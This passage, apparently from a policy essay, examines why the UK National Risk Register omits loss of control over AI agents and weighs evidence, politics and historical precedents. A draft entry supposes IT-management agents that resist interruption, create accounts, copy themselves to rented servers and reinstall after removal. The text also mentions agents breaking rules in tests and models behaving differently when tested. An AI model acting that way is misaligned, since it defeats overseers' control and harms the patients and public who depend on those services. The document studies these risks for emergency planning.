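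A defender of the omission could reply that the government can wait. Departments now reassess risks whenever new evidence appears, and they could add loss of control to the NSRA within months if AI agents became more dangerous. This makes the omission less worrying than it would have been in 2019, when the government revised the assessment only every two years.

But officials can update a document much faster than hospitals and cloud companies can prepare for an emergency. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that a short assessment period may leave too little time to build the capabilities a country needs, and that if the period is too long, it becomes unclear who has to act. According to Boyd and Wilson, the European Commission recommends looking ahead at least 25 to 35 years, which would make it very hard to say anything useful about AI. Five years is a reasonable compromise if officials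 consider the AI systems people will be using by then.

### Whether a weak assessment should mean no entry

The scenario could belong in a register even if its likelihood is very low. In the matrix of the 2025 register, the UK government gave at least eleven risks the lowest likelihood score, a chance below 0.2% over five years. They include a major accident on a large passenger ship, an explosion at a chemical site and the accidental release of a pathogen from a laboratory. Officials evidently think some emergencies are worth planning for even if they will probably not happen for centuries.

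The sceptic answers that these likelihoods are low but well understood. Engineers know a great deal about ships and chemical plants, so a figure below 0.2% reflects real knowledge, while the same figure for loss of control could be a guess. But each score in the register comes with a confidence rating, so officials could publish loss of control with a low confidence rating.

Boyd and Wilson consider it a critical error to exclude global catastrophes from national assessments. They looked at five national assessments and Kohler looked at nine, and each appeared to include few such risks or none. Boyd and Wilson argue that a government can decide whether to spend money on a danger only after describing it and comparing it with others. On this view, officials who omit a risk because its likelihood is uncertain have made that decision without doing the comparison.

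They also make a stronger claim, based on simple estimates, that several existential risks have a higher expected death toll over a single year than all the natural hazards usually included combined. This claim is harder to apply to AI. A 0.001% yearly chance of everyone in the UK dying gives an expected 690 deaths a year, more than many listed hazards. But if the true chance is a thousand times lower, the figure is less than one, and officials currently have no evidence to show which is closer. Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. A planner could fully accept that standard and still include a contained emergency, because it would not be apocalyptic.

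Each entry also requires departments to write plans, which local officials have limited time to read. If a scenario's likelihood could be anything from negligible to 25%, officials need another reason to believe that planning for it would be worthwhile. For loss of control, they have a reason to take some cheap measures, such as keeping paper procedures in hospitals, because these would also help after a cyber attack.

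### A draft entry

The draft below imitates the structure of an NRR entry. The numbers are invented, and the likelihood comes from the step-by-step example above. Officials could write an entry like this but might reach different conclusions.

| Part of the entry | Draft |
|---|---|
| Name | Loss of control over AI agents in essential services |
| Scenario | A company that manages IT for hospitals and councils uses AI agents to install updates and repair faults. Several agents start blocking changes that would interrupt their tasks. They create new accounts, copy themselves to rented servers and return after staff remove them. Staff take four days to realise that this is not an ordinary fault. |
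| Scale | 40 hospital trusts and 60 councils lose most of their IT for three weeks. Full recovery takes six months. |
| Type and period | Non-malicious, five years |
| Likelihood | 0.5% (score 2), with a range from below 0.2% to about 13% |
| Impact | Score 4: between 201 and 1,000 deaths, mostly from delayed treatment, and costs in the billions of pounds |
| Confidence | Low for likelihood, moderate for impact |
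| Variations | Staff remove the agents within two days; an attacker releases similar agents on purpose |
| Response needed | Paper records, emergency staffing, a joint team to find copies of the agents, and a quick decision about disconnecting cloud services |

This scenario requires only agents that use computers well and do not readily accept interruptions. They need neither superintelligence nor a plan to take over the world. People eventually regain control, but the agents do great harm.

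The expert panels would probably challenge the impact score first. Infosecurity Magazine reports that officials rated a new scenario, a cyber attack on water infrastructure, as only "moderate", with up to 200 deaths, although the disruption could last several months. A department would have to explain why losing hospital IT for three weeks would kill more people than that. It could compare death rates during earlier hospital IT failures, which does not require any theory about AI. Even if the impact score came out lower, a 3 would still be enough for the register.

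The panels might also ask why the agents would behave like this. The department could cite the summer's tests, in which agents broke rules to complete their tasks, but those agents did not resist removal for weeks. This is the weakest part of the draft. AISI could study the question by repeatedly trying to remove agents from a simulated hospital network.

### What a planner would still lack

A local planner with this entry would know roughly which services to protect and for how long, but not when to declare an emergency. The draft does not give the point at which a fault, such as one agent ignoring one instruction, becomes a crisis, such as several agents that keep returning. The planner would also not know how many hospitals use similar agents, because no public body has to count them.

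The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described some of the same gaps in *Guardrails for growth*, a report on AI safety and security published on 18 November 2026. It identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, the first of which was "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". Others included the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of powers to restrict or halt the use of an AI system. The committee was writing about regulation, not the register, but a planner needs much of the same information.

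A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrast it with a capability threshold, which describes what an AI system must not be able to do. Their example is a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. A similar rule for the draft scenario might be that a new AI agent must not add more than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a week-long hospital outage. Measuring that increase would be at least as hard as scoring the NRR entry.

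AI companies have not filled this gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the companies' published safety policies, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving them a measurable meaning. Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. A government department therefore cannot simply copy a threshold from these companies.

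The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to make these decisions with advice from researchers and answer to Parliament for them. It did not find that the evidence was too weak to start. The Royal Academy of Engineering had already warned that when a government is unclear about how much risk it accepts, organisations do not know how much planning to do, especially for unlikely disasters with severe effects. A hospital manager who reads the draft entry would face this problem. Keeping enough trained staff to work on paper for three weeks costs much more than keeping enough for two days, and nobody has told the manager which the government expects.

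## Political and credibility reasons for leaving the scenario out

Officials may have had reasons besides weak evidence for leaving loss of control out of the National Risk Register (NRR). They may have worried that people would laugh at an entry or panic about it, or that it would annoy AI companies and the US government. When an MP asked the minister Dan Jarvis about the omission in February 2026, Jarvis mentioned none of these concerns. A political explanation therefore has to rely on what officials have said about AI in other settings and on motives that critics infer.

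Former officials have said little about why the scenario was left out. Darren Jones, who presented the 2026 register to Parliament, called for an international AI treaty after leaving the Cabinet Office, but he was arguing for regulation and did not explain the register.

| Possible reason | What supports it |
|---|---|
| It sounds like science fiction | Officials have said they want to avoid this in speeches |
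| It would alarm the public | Officials have said they want to avoid this in speeches |
| Local planners would trust the register less | No official statement; a reconstruction |
| It distracts from present harms | Officials and peers have said this about AI policy in general |
| It would harm growth and relations with AI companies | Ministers have raised similar concerns about regulation; critics infer a wider influence |
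| Talk of takeover helps large AI companies | A US vice president and a Lords committee have raised this; a former minister mentions the charge of "marketing hype" |

Most of these are better reasons to word an entry carefully than to omit it. The most serious is the UK's dependence on American AI companies, but it does not fit the dates of the omissions very well.

### Sounding like science fiction

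In *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, McCallum (2025), the head of MI5, qualified his remarks before raising the possibility of AI systems evading human control. He said he would choose his words carefully because of "the risk of hype and scare-mongering", that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", and that he was, on the whole, a "tech optimist". He gave no such disclaimer when he described Russian arson and Iranian murder plots in the same speech.

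The disclaimer only partly worked. Insurance Journal's *UK Spy Chief Warns of AI Danger, Though Not Disaster-Movie Doom* (2025), a Reuters story, reported his caution accurately but also described a film series in which an AI system becomes self-aware and tries to wipe out humanity. Anyone who drafts a register entry on loss of control can expect similar coverage.

Lord Leong, a government whip, was similarly careful when he answered peers including Clement-Jones (2026) in *AI Systems*, a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026. He said McCallum's warning was about responsibility, not "panic or science fiction scenarios". People who want the government to do more also expect to be accused of science fiction. In a Lords debate on superintelligence on 29 January, which Westminster Brief has transcribed, one peer listed several ways AI might escape control and added that many experts considered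 them possible, "not mere science fiction".

The best argument for leaving the scenario out is that emergency planning depends on persuading busy people to prepare for things they have never seen. If a minister is ridiculed for warning about robots, hospital managers may pay less attention to the next warning about power cuts.

McCallum raised the subject despite the risk of ridicule, and MI5 opened a centre to study it a year later, so officials can evidently withstand ridicule. An entry can also describe a mundane version of the scenario, such as IT agents that keep reinstalling themselves on hospital networks, which has little in common with the films. Leong ended his speech by saying that the real danger was "failing to think enough", which is hard to reconcile with avoiding a subject because it sounds odd.

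### Alarming the public

Prime Minister Burnham told MPs in November 2026 that the future of AI was not "all doom" and that he did not wish to be alarmist, The Straits Times reported. The same concern could make officials reluctant to publish a risk assessment entry on loss of control.

An ordinary household can do little about an AI agent in a cloud provider's network, whereas it can store water before a drought or leave home before a flood. An official could reasonably think that a warning nobody can act on does more harm than good. Such a warning might also put patients off useful AI tools, such as software that helps doctors read scans. Leong told the Lords that trust is "what turns safety into growth", so a government that wants people to adopt AI has a reason to avoid alarming them.

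However, officials already publish a lot of frightening material. In the register's pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill. A month before the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science published its Take-Off scenario about a deceptive AI system. If officials' main concern were public alarm, they would have withheld that scenario too.

They have also been blunt about other dangers from AI. Dame Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, told a Lords inquiry in 2023 that she was "extremely worried" about AI-generated disinformation and wanted a public awareness campaign. The National Cyber Security Centre has said the country should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. In both cases a person is misusing AI, which suggests that officials are more comfortable alarming people when there is a human enemy. But the public can also do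 something about disinformation, such as checking where a video came from.

Publishing the scenario can also protect public trust. Passengers are not usually frightened to learn that an airline has a plan for engine failure. If an AI agent shut down hospitals and the public then learned that ministers had a private list of such scenarios, the omission could damage trust more than a published entry would have.

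### Keeping the trust of local planners

Local resilience forums have little time and many hazards to plan for. If the Cabinet Office sent them a risk that seemed absurd, their members might doubt the rest of the assessment. This explanation is a reconstruction, since no official has given it as the reason for the omission, but it is consistent with the 2022 decision to drop chronic risks from the classified assessment for the sake of planners.

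The concern is reasonable for a scenario about superintelligence, but less so for a contained emergency. A county's emergency planning officer could prepare for one, for instance by finding out which local hospitals and councils share an IT supplier.

In early 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee used the NRR's impact scale to describe security risks from language models in its report *Large language models and generative AI*. It noted that AI might be both a chronic and an acute risk. The committee kept existential risk off the scale and discussed it separately. Officials could protect the NRR's reputation by doing the same.

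The register can also lose credibility by leaving risks out. After Covid-19, the government had to explain why it had planned for influenza and not for other kinds of pandemic. A planner whose hospitals had just lost their IT to a runaway AI agent would want to know why Whitehall had listed the danger but left it off the list the planner received. The Cabinet Office could settle much of this by showing a draft entry to a few local forums and asking whether they would use it.

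### Distraction from present harms

The Lords committee made the most detailed case that governments were paying too much attention to catastrophe. Its report came out on 2 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. Antoniou, of the University of Essex, summarised it as criticising the government's "disproportionate emphasis on AI safety". The committee wanted ministers to support innovation and deal with harms that were already happening. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) says the committee thought the UK would otherwise fall behind its competitors and depend on foreign companies for a critical technology.

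The committee expected AI to make existing crimes easier before it created new kinds of danger. It thought that the most immediate security risks over the next three years would have minor to moderate impacts on the register's scale, which means no more than 200 deaths. It wrote a reasonable worst case for each of four risks:

- **Cyber attack:** attackers use language models to infect more public services or infrastructure.
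- **Terrorism:** attacks increase because of AI-generated propaganda or weapons instructions.
- **Child abuse images:** illegal material becomes so common that the police cannot cope.
- **Disinformation:** interference undermines confidence in a national election, and people disagree about the result for years.

All four scenarios involve misuse. The committee listed loss of control among the ways AI could cause harm, but did not include it in these near-term scenarios. It judged a catastrophe, meaning more than 1,000 deaths or over £10 billion in damage, unlikely within three years, although it could not rule one out. It was even more confident that existential risks would not materialise, and IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* quotes its view of the next three years and the next decade.

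The three-year period ends in February 2027, and so far the committee has been right. AI has not caused a disaster on that scale, while misuse has grown. Burnham said there were more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. A minister with one spare team of cyber specialists would have good reason to assign it to those attacks.

However, the committee chose this period. At the start of the inquiry, it said it would look at "the here and now" and at how language models were likely to develop over three years, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The register covers accidents over five years. An official who used the committee's judgement in an entry published today would be relying on a forecast that expires in two months and that peers made when AI agents could do very little.

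Its members did not want loss of control kept off official lists, either. They complained that there was no agreed way to assess AI risks, which made it difficult to judge "the magnitude of the issues and priorities". They asked the government to publish an AI risk register, preferably aligned with the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has a register but has not published it. If ministers had followed this advice, outsiders could compare loss of control with fraud and cyber attacks and judge whether it was getting too much attention.

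The distraction objection therefore applies more strongly to budgets than to the NRR. Officials added water-company hacking to the 2026 edition without having to drop river flooding. An extra entry takes assessors, reviewers and planners some time, but much less than a new research programme or law would.

### Growth and dependence on AI companies

Ministers rarely describe the choice as one between safety and growth. The clearest ministerial statement of the dilemma came in the debate of 8 January 2026, when Leong told peers that without a shared scientific understanding of AI, "we risk underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation". Whittaker had called this the "Goldilocks problem" when summarising the Lords committee's report in *Large language models and generative AI*. Leong was explaining the government's approach to regulation and did not mention the NRR.

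When several peers asked about the UK's dependence on foreign AI companies, he acknowledged that "US companies are the main providers of today's frontier model capabilities". The UK wanted access to the best models while protecting its own interests, so it had signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere.

Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, suggested that large technology companies might be allowed to override the need for human control in their own interests. He interrupted Leong to ask whether regulating only the uses of AI gave developers "a free pass". Leong replied that AI has several layers, from infrastructure to models, and that the government was still working out which of them to regulate.

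Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened the debate on superintelligence by calling for international limits on its development. He said he understood why ministers did not want to seem to be overregulating an industry in which the UK ranked third in the world for investment. Hunt also congratulated the minister's department on a new scheme, backed by $1 million from Meta, to bring AI experts into Whitehall. The scheme illustrates how closely the department works with companies whose products it may have to describe as dangerous, though it has nothing to do with risk assessment.

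Another peer asked the government to recognise the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI as a national security priority. The minister replied that AI must remain "secure and controllable" and described the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI), but did not take up the request. The minister ended by saying that the country's resilience depended on "our being competitive in an AI-enabled world". Critics can reasonably infer that concern for economic growth affects what ministers are willing to say. But the minister's view of resilience is also an ordinary one for a minister to hold, and a country with no AI expertise would have trouble stopping a rogue agent.

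The best argument for tact is that it helps the government keep its access to companies' models. AISI tests models under voluntary agreements, as one peer pointed out on 29 January. If a company took offence and stopped cooperating, the government would know less about loss of control. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

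AI companies would have little reason to object to a scenario about hospital IT in the NRR. A register entry imposes no rules on them, and the government already publishes scenarios about failing banks, chemical explosions and sinking passenger ships while those industries continue to deal with their departments. The heads of AI companies have also said more alarming things than any official would put in the NRR. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned that week that people were about to gain "almost unimaginable power" without clearly being mature enough for it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause if everyone else joined in.

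A company might still resist if it saw the entry as a first step toward government demands. Once a risk is in the NSRA, a department has to try to prevent it, and for AI that would eventually mean asking developers to do something. This is a more plausible reason for companies to apply pressure than taking offence. DSIT would also have a conflict of interest, since it promotes the AI industry and would probably be responsible for the risk. The Treasury manages a similar conflict over the financial sector.

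### The attitude of the Trump administration

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Sixty countries signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and the UK did not. A few days later the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Clement-Jones called the change inexplicable and said it muddled two different ideas. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the centre kept the job of testing models for national security risks.

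Loss of control remained part of the British institute's work after the name change, so the order of events does not establish that the UK was following Washington. A government can rename an institute to please an ally without changing what its staff do.

Several peers assumed that American opposition limited what the UK could achieve. One said in the debate of 29 January that while President Trump was in the White House, the United States would not regulate AI development and was more likely to "stand in the way" of others. Another feared a "winner-takes-all world" in which restraint by Western countries would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop the technology first. These arguments concern treaties and moratoriums, and they don't apply to a British list of emergencies, which would not slow down American laboratories or help North Korean ones.

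American pressure may have made an entry less attractive after 2025, but it cannot explain the original omission. Officials left loss of control out of the 2023 register while Joe Biden was president, a few months before his government signed a declaration at Bletchley about "issues of control". The omission lasted through Rishi Sunak's government, which organised the summit, and into Keir Starmer's, which renamed the institute.

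### Whether talk of takeover helps large companies

Some critics think warnings about AI takeover benefit the companies that make AI. The warnings make their products sound very capable, which attracts investors. They may also lead governments to write safety rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Vance made a version of this argument in Paris, where he said governments should ask who benefits when a dominant company requests safety regulation.

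The Lords committee noted that some organisations "may have interests in emphasising or downplaying risk", and it warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, where an industry gains too much influence over its regulators. An official who shares this suspicion may not want the government to endorse a scenario that companies could use in their marketing.

Jones reported the same suspicion in his letter to Burnham and two heads of international organisations. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes him as writing that the debate ranged "from the end of humanity to claims of 'marketing hype' pre-IPO" (before AI companies sold shares to the public). He thought governments should step in either way. Jones wrote after Coxon, a departing Anthropic employee, had said "This is not a marketing stunt" and warned that the people building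 AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

A claim can be true even if the company making it benefits from it. Officials can check AI companies' claims against AISI's tests and the accounts of organisations that AI agents have attacked, just as they check a flood-barrier company's figures against river gauges.

Vance suggested that companies exaggerate danger to get rules that suit them, while Clement-Jones feared that they would resist rules that keep people in control. The same company could do both, by warning about superintelligence in general terms while lobbying against a specific duty to report incidents. A scenario with a named department, a likelihood and a list of failed safeguards would be more useful to a regulator than to a company's marketing team.

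### How speaking became easier

Ministers have been willing to mention loss of control since 2023, though they seemed to find it uncomfortable. Sunak began his speech before the Bletchley summit by saying that he really wanted to give "the easy speech", about the opportunities of AI. A month earlier, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, had told the United Nations that the summit would address the risk of "losing control of the machines", according to LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023).

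The subject then became less prominent in prime ministers' speeches. In his June speech, *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* (2026), Starmer said that completely removing the guardrails on AI might leave some communities behind, concentrate wealth and power in fewer hands, and make children less safe online. He did not include AI systems escaping control among these consequences.

By January 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties supported a campaign by the organisation ControlAI whose demands included a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, so a minister who raised the subject that year was unlikely to be alone in taking it seriously.

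Burnham went much further than Starmer. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", after which AI might improve itself in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. The Prime Minister's Office announced that he wanted countries to "draw a line in the sand" and agree on a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. He quoted AISI's conclusion that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. AISI believed this but was "highly uncertain" about it.

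Burnham had more support for saying this than his predecessors. AI agents had attacked real organisations that summer, and the cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had happened only days earlier. He also had AISI's letter and had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days before. He called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July. Before then, his advisers had wanted to move away from a "US-centric model" of AI strategy, according to a Financial Times report discussed in UnHerd (2026). UnHerd doubted that the UK had an alternative, since the United States and China dominate the industry.

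The US and Chinese governments had also begun to talk about human control. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while Trump rejected guardrails in public (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At the White House that month, Xi Jinping urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*). China's account of the meeting emphasised preventing the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

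They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi again wanted the technology kept under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI. He said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement, but also that American companies had to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

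The agreement is mostly about what armies should delegate to machines, so it is not an official warning that AI may escape control. Neither government has explained how it will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agreement does make the subject safer for a British minister to raise. A member of Trump's cabinet has called a promise on the subject one of the main achievements of a presidential trip, so saying that humans should stay in charge is unlikely to offend Washington. Proposing binding rules would still be politically risky, because Trump still opposes them.

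### Why leaders say what the register omits

The gap between speeches and the register predates Burnham. Dowden gave his warning to the United Nations a month after the government published a register that had his foreword but no entry on loss of control. His opinion probably had not changed much in that time, but the speech and the register had different purposes.

Ministers have a reason to prefer speeches to an entry in the register, though none has admitted to it. In a speech, a leader can ask others to act, as Burnham did when he asked AI companies to be open about what they knew and other governments to join a compact. An entry in the register would have required his own government to act, starting with making a department responsible for the risk and having hospitals prepare for it. If an emergency then went badly, the entry would also be a record of what ministers had known and had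 failed to prepare for. But this reason applies equally to pandemics and power cuts, which are in the register.

A prime minister can also say in a speech that humans must always keep control without deciding whether the chance of losing it is 0.2% or 20%, but the assessors who fill in the risk matrix have to choose a likelihood.

Delay may explain part of the gap. Officials finished the 2026 register before the summer's incidents became public and at least four months before Burnham's statement. A new edition takes time, and the government may already have added loss of control to the classified assessment.

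The next public edition will therefore be a good test of the political explanations. The prime minister has already described the danger on live television and in a press release, so fear of ridicule or public alarm will be a much less plausible reason for another omission. Officials could still say that the likelihood is hard to estimate. Otherwise, the most likely explanation would be that no department wants the job, or that ministers do not want to ask developers and hospitals to pay for the preparations.

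## How unprecedented hazards entered risk registers before

Officials can put a hazard on the National Risk Register (NRR) before it has caused an emergency in the UK. They added severe solar storms in 2012, although none had blacked out the country, and the register also includes "nuclear miscalculation" between other countries, which has never led to a nuclear strike. But officials usually had other support for including these hazards, such as an old disaster, a physical theory or a near miss abroad. Loss of control over AI has some of this support, though less than most of the hazards officials have accepted.

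### The entry rules did not ask for a precedent

The British risk register was a response to the floods, fuel protests and foot and mouth outbreak of 2000 and 2001 and to the 9/11 attacks, according to John Tesh, then the Cabinet Office official responsible for it (CSaP, 2012). Tesh said the British approach had previously emphasised improvisation.

The rules for adding a hazard were more open than this history suggests. In autumn 2010 Sir John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser, asked a panel of outside experts how to avoid being surprised by rare disasters. Their advice became the Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks* (2012), which has an annex listing the four tests that a scenario had to pass:

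- It had to meet the legal definition of an emergency, for example by seriously damaging human welfare.
- It could not be extremely unlikely.
- It had to be too big for local responders to manage with the resources they had.
- It had to teach planners something new about consequences that many emergencies share, or be serious enough for someone to decide whether it needed its own plan.

None of these tests requires the hazard to have happened before. If a suggestion failed them, or there was too little evidence, officials put it on a "risks under review list" and reconsidered it every year.

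The panel thought that experts' habits were also an obstacle. Many scientists fear making a false claim more than missing a real danger. Waiting for more data may protect a scientist's reputation, but a government deciding whether to evacuate a town cannot always wait. Experts can also be wrong about what is possible. The Government Office for Science cited the 2011 earthquake in Japan, which was stronger than specialists had thought that part of the fault could produce.

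A decade later, the House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) reached a similar conclusion. It found that the government's assessment was biased against unlikely disasters with severe effects, and argued that the process should not depend on historical data. The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) agreed with "the spirit" of the report.

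### Icelandic eruptions

The register that the government published in March 2010 did not mention volcanoes. In April, the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began a 39-day eruption. Authorities in 12 European countries closed 300 airports because ash can damage aircraft engines. The closures disrupted the journeys of 7 million people and cost airlines $1.7 billion. Beddington later told the House of Lords committee that "nobody had thought about any risk from volcanoes in Iceland".

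Dr Sue Loughlin of the British Geological Survey said that the volcanic ash incident "wasn't particularly a surprise" to volcanologists, in evidence that an MP quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (2011). Beddington (2010), in *Science advice & risk management in government*, counted 205 historical eruptions in Iceland, or about 25 per century. At that rate, the chance of at least one eruption in any five years is about 70%. The Foundation for Science and Technology (2010) summarised a discussion in which Beddington attributed the hazard's omission from the risk register to a quiet period of about 50 years. Officials had apparently taken that quiet period as a sign that there was little danger.

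The UK government consulted geologists and meteorologists and added two kinds of volcanic eruption to the 2012 edition of its National Risk Register, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Main Changes to the National Risk Register* (2012). One is an ash-rich eruption like that of 2010. The other is a gas-rich eruption modelled on the Laki eruption of 1783–84, which spread a poisonous smog across Europe and led to crop failures, famine and thousands of deaths. The government called a gas-rich eruption "one of the highest-priority risks" facing the country, as quoted in the Associated Press' *Solar storms join floods, terrorism as risks to UK* (2012).

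The 2010 eruption made officials look at volcanoes, but the scenario that worried them most came from records of the Laki eruption more than 200 years earlier. Officials could likewise treat the AI incidents of summer 2026 as a reason to examine worse versions. They would have to construct those versions themselves, because there is no historical account of something like AI agents disabling a country's hospitals.

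### Severe solar storms

Severe space weather entered the register in the same edition. The worst storms begin when the Sun throws out a mass of charged particles. When these reach the Earth, they disturb its magnetic field, which drives electrical currents through long conductors such as power lines. The currents can damage transformers that take weeks or months to repair, and the storm can also disable satellite navigation and radio. The House of Lords committee considered resilience the best defence, because nobody can accurately predict these storms or fully prevent the damage.

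The most famous solar storm struck in 1859, when there were telegraphs but no national grids or satellites, so there was no precedent for the emergency one could cause today. Engineers had to estimate the effects of a modern storm by combining what they knew about the Sun with what they knew about present-day equipment. The Government Office for Science used space weather as its example of a risk that experts had identified but did not understand well, and officials still listed it in the risk register.

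Space weather also had an influential supporter in Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2008 to 2013. His successor, Sir Mark Walport, credited him with identifying it as a major risk (House of Lords, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2020). Beddington told the same hearing that the chief scientific adviser had played only a very minor part in the national assessment when he took the job, and that he "started to make fusses" as emergencies occurred. By the time he left, scientists were working closely with the Cabinet Office team that ran the assessment.

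In the 2026 matrix, the UK government gives severe space weather a likelihood of 5–25% and a "significant" impact. It gives the same scores to digital resilience failure, which means a widespread IT outage. Officials had seen an IT outage two years earlier, but they still have to rely mostly on calculation to estimate what a severe solar storm would do today.

### A national power failure

Britain's national grid has never failed completely. If it did, water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications would soon fail as well, according to the UK government.

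The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal led officials to revise this entry, but they had already recognised the danger. In December 2020, Beddington cited the register's score for electricity disruption as an example in evidence to the House of Lords. He thought it odd that the method scored the impact only slightly below that of the Covid-19 pandemic.

A national blackout is unprecedented in size, but engineers know how the parts of a grid depend on one another, and they learn from every local power cut. They can also model how one failure causes the next. AI researchers can test whether an agent copies itself to another computer, but they do not have a similar model of how thousands of agents, companies and cloud providers would interact in an emergency.

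### "Disease X" and the limits of precedent

The pathogen in the register's "disease X" scenario is hypothetical, but officials can use past pandemics to estimate how often they occur. Beddington (2013), in *Threats and opportunities*, counted six influenza pandemics in 120 years and put the chance of another within 20 years at about 65%. The same rate implies a chance of about 23% over five years, which is within the 5–25% range that officials give disease X in the 2026 register.

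Before Covid-19, UK risk assessors relied on precedent and underestimated new infectious diseases. The 2017 register listed pandemic influenza, with up to 750,000 deaths, separately from emerging infectious diseases such as new coronaviruses, with "up to 100 fatalities". Walport told the House of Lords that the example for emerging diseases was SARS, which caused a fairly limited outbreak. Unlike people with Covid-19, people with SARS were most infectious when they were sickest, so health workers could contain it more easily. By January 2023, the UK had recorded some 211,000 Covid-19 deaths, more than 2,000 times the estimate, as a peer pointed out in a debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

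The register already included a new coronavirus, based on a real outbreak, but the entry was still badly wrong. Officials who based an AI scenario closely on the incidents of summer 2026 could make the same mistake, because staff were able to shut those agents down and the next ones may be harder to stop. Walport's remedy for pandemics was to write several scenarios for each risk. He had added one for use in emergencies, about a disease more like smallpox, with a much higher death rate than Covid-19.

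### Nuclear miscalculation

The 2026 register includes "Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies". This entry is probably at least three years old, because it is not among the additions the government announced for 2026, and the 2025 edition listed the same risks as the 2023 one.

No country has fired a nuclear weapon at another by mistake, but the UK government gives the scenario a likelihood of 1–5% and a "significant" impact in the 2026 matrix. It does not explain these scores in its guide to the register. Officials could have drawn on what scientists know about nuclear explosions, and on near misses such as India's accidental firing of an unarmed missile into Pakistan in March 2022. They would still have had to judge how leaders and commanders in other countries would react under pressure.

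A nuclear exchange is the closest precedent for loss of control over AI. The danger depends on technology and human decisions, it can change within days, and most of it is outside the UK's control. There is no series of past exchanges from which to calculate a likelihood.

A sceptic can point out that nuclear weapons are known to work, whereas experts disagree about whether AI agents would resist removal for long enough to cause an emergency at all. Governments also know which countries have nuclear weapons, and experts have studied nuclear crises for decades. The example of nuclear miscalculation shows that officials will put a number on a disaster that has never happened, but there they were uncertain mainly about whether people would start it.

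### Asteroids in US planning

The United States has planned for asteroid and comet impacts, a hazard with even less recent precedent. No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, but the White House published a national strategy for such impacts in 2018, and NASA has an office for planetary defence. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

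Walport was less sure that a national register was the right place for such extreme events. He told the House of Lords that a single nation was unlikely to tackle a very large asteroid, and that how much attention to give the risk was a political question. In the United States, one agency had the telescopes, the expertise and the responsibility.

The science also helped asteroid impacts enter risk registers. Craters show that large impacts have happened, and astronomers can often calculate a known asteroid's path decades ahead, so searching for asteroids reduces uncertainty about the risk. Testing AI models reduces uncertainty less reliably, because some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it.

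### Entries that followed an event

Some entries fit the sceptic's claim much better. Digital resilience failure entered the register two years after the 2024 IT outage, and volcanic eruptions entered in the 2012 edition, about two years after the April 2010 eruption. At the same speed, an entry prompted by the AI incidents of summer 2026 would appear in 2028, although officials now update the classified assessment more often.

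A hazard can enter a risk register without having caused a national disaster. The UK government added a cyber attack on water infrastructure to its register to reflect "reported cyber attacks targeting the water sector", none of which it describes as a national emergency. It also added accidental damage to the gas network and serious disruption to the criminal justice system, for which it cites no event, only "the potential for sudden strain on essential services".

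| Hazard | When officials listed it | Official likelihood | What they could work from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic eruption | 2012 | Not given here; Iceland has about 25 eruptions per century | The 2010 ash cloud, Laki and geological expertise |
| Severe space weather | 2012 | 5–25% | The 1859 storm, physics and Beddington's support |
| National power failure | By 2020 | Low | Engineering models, local power cuts and later the Iberian blackout |
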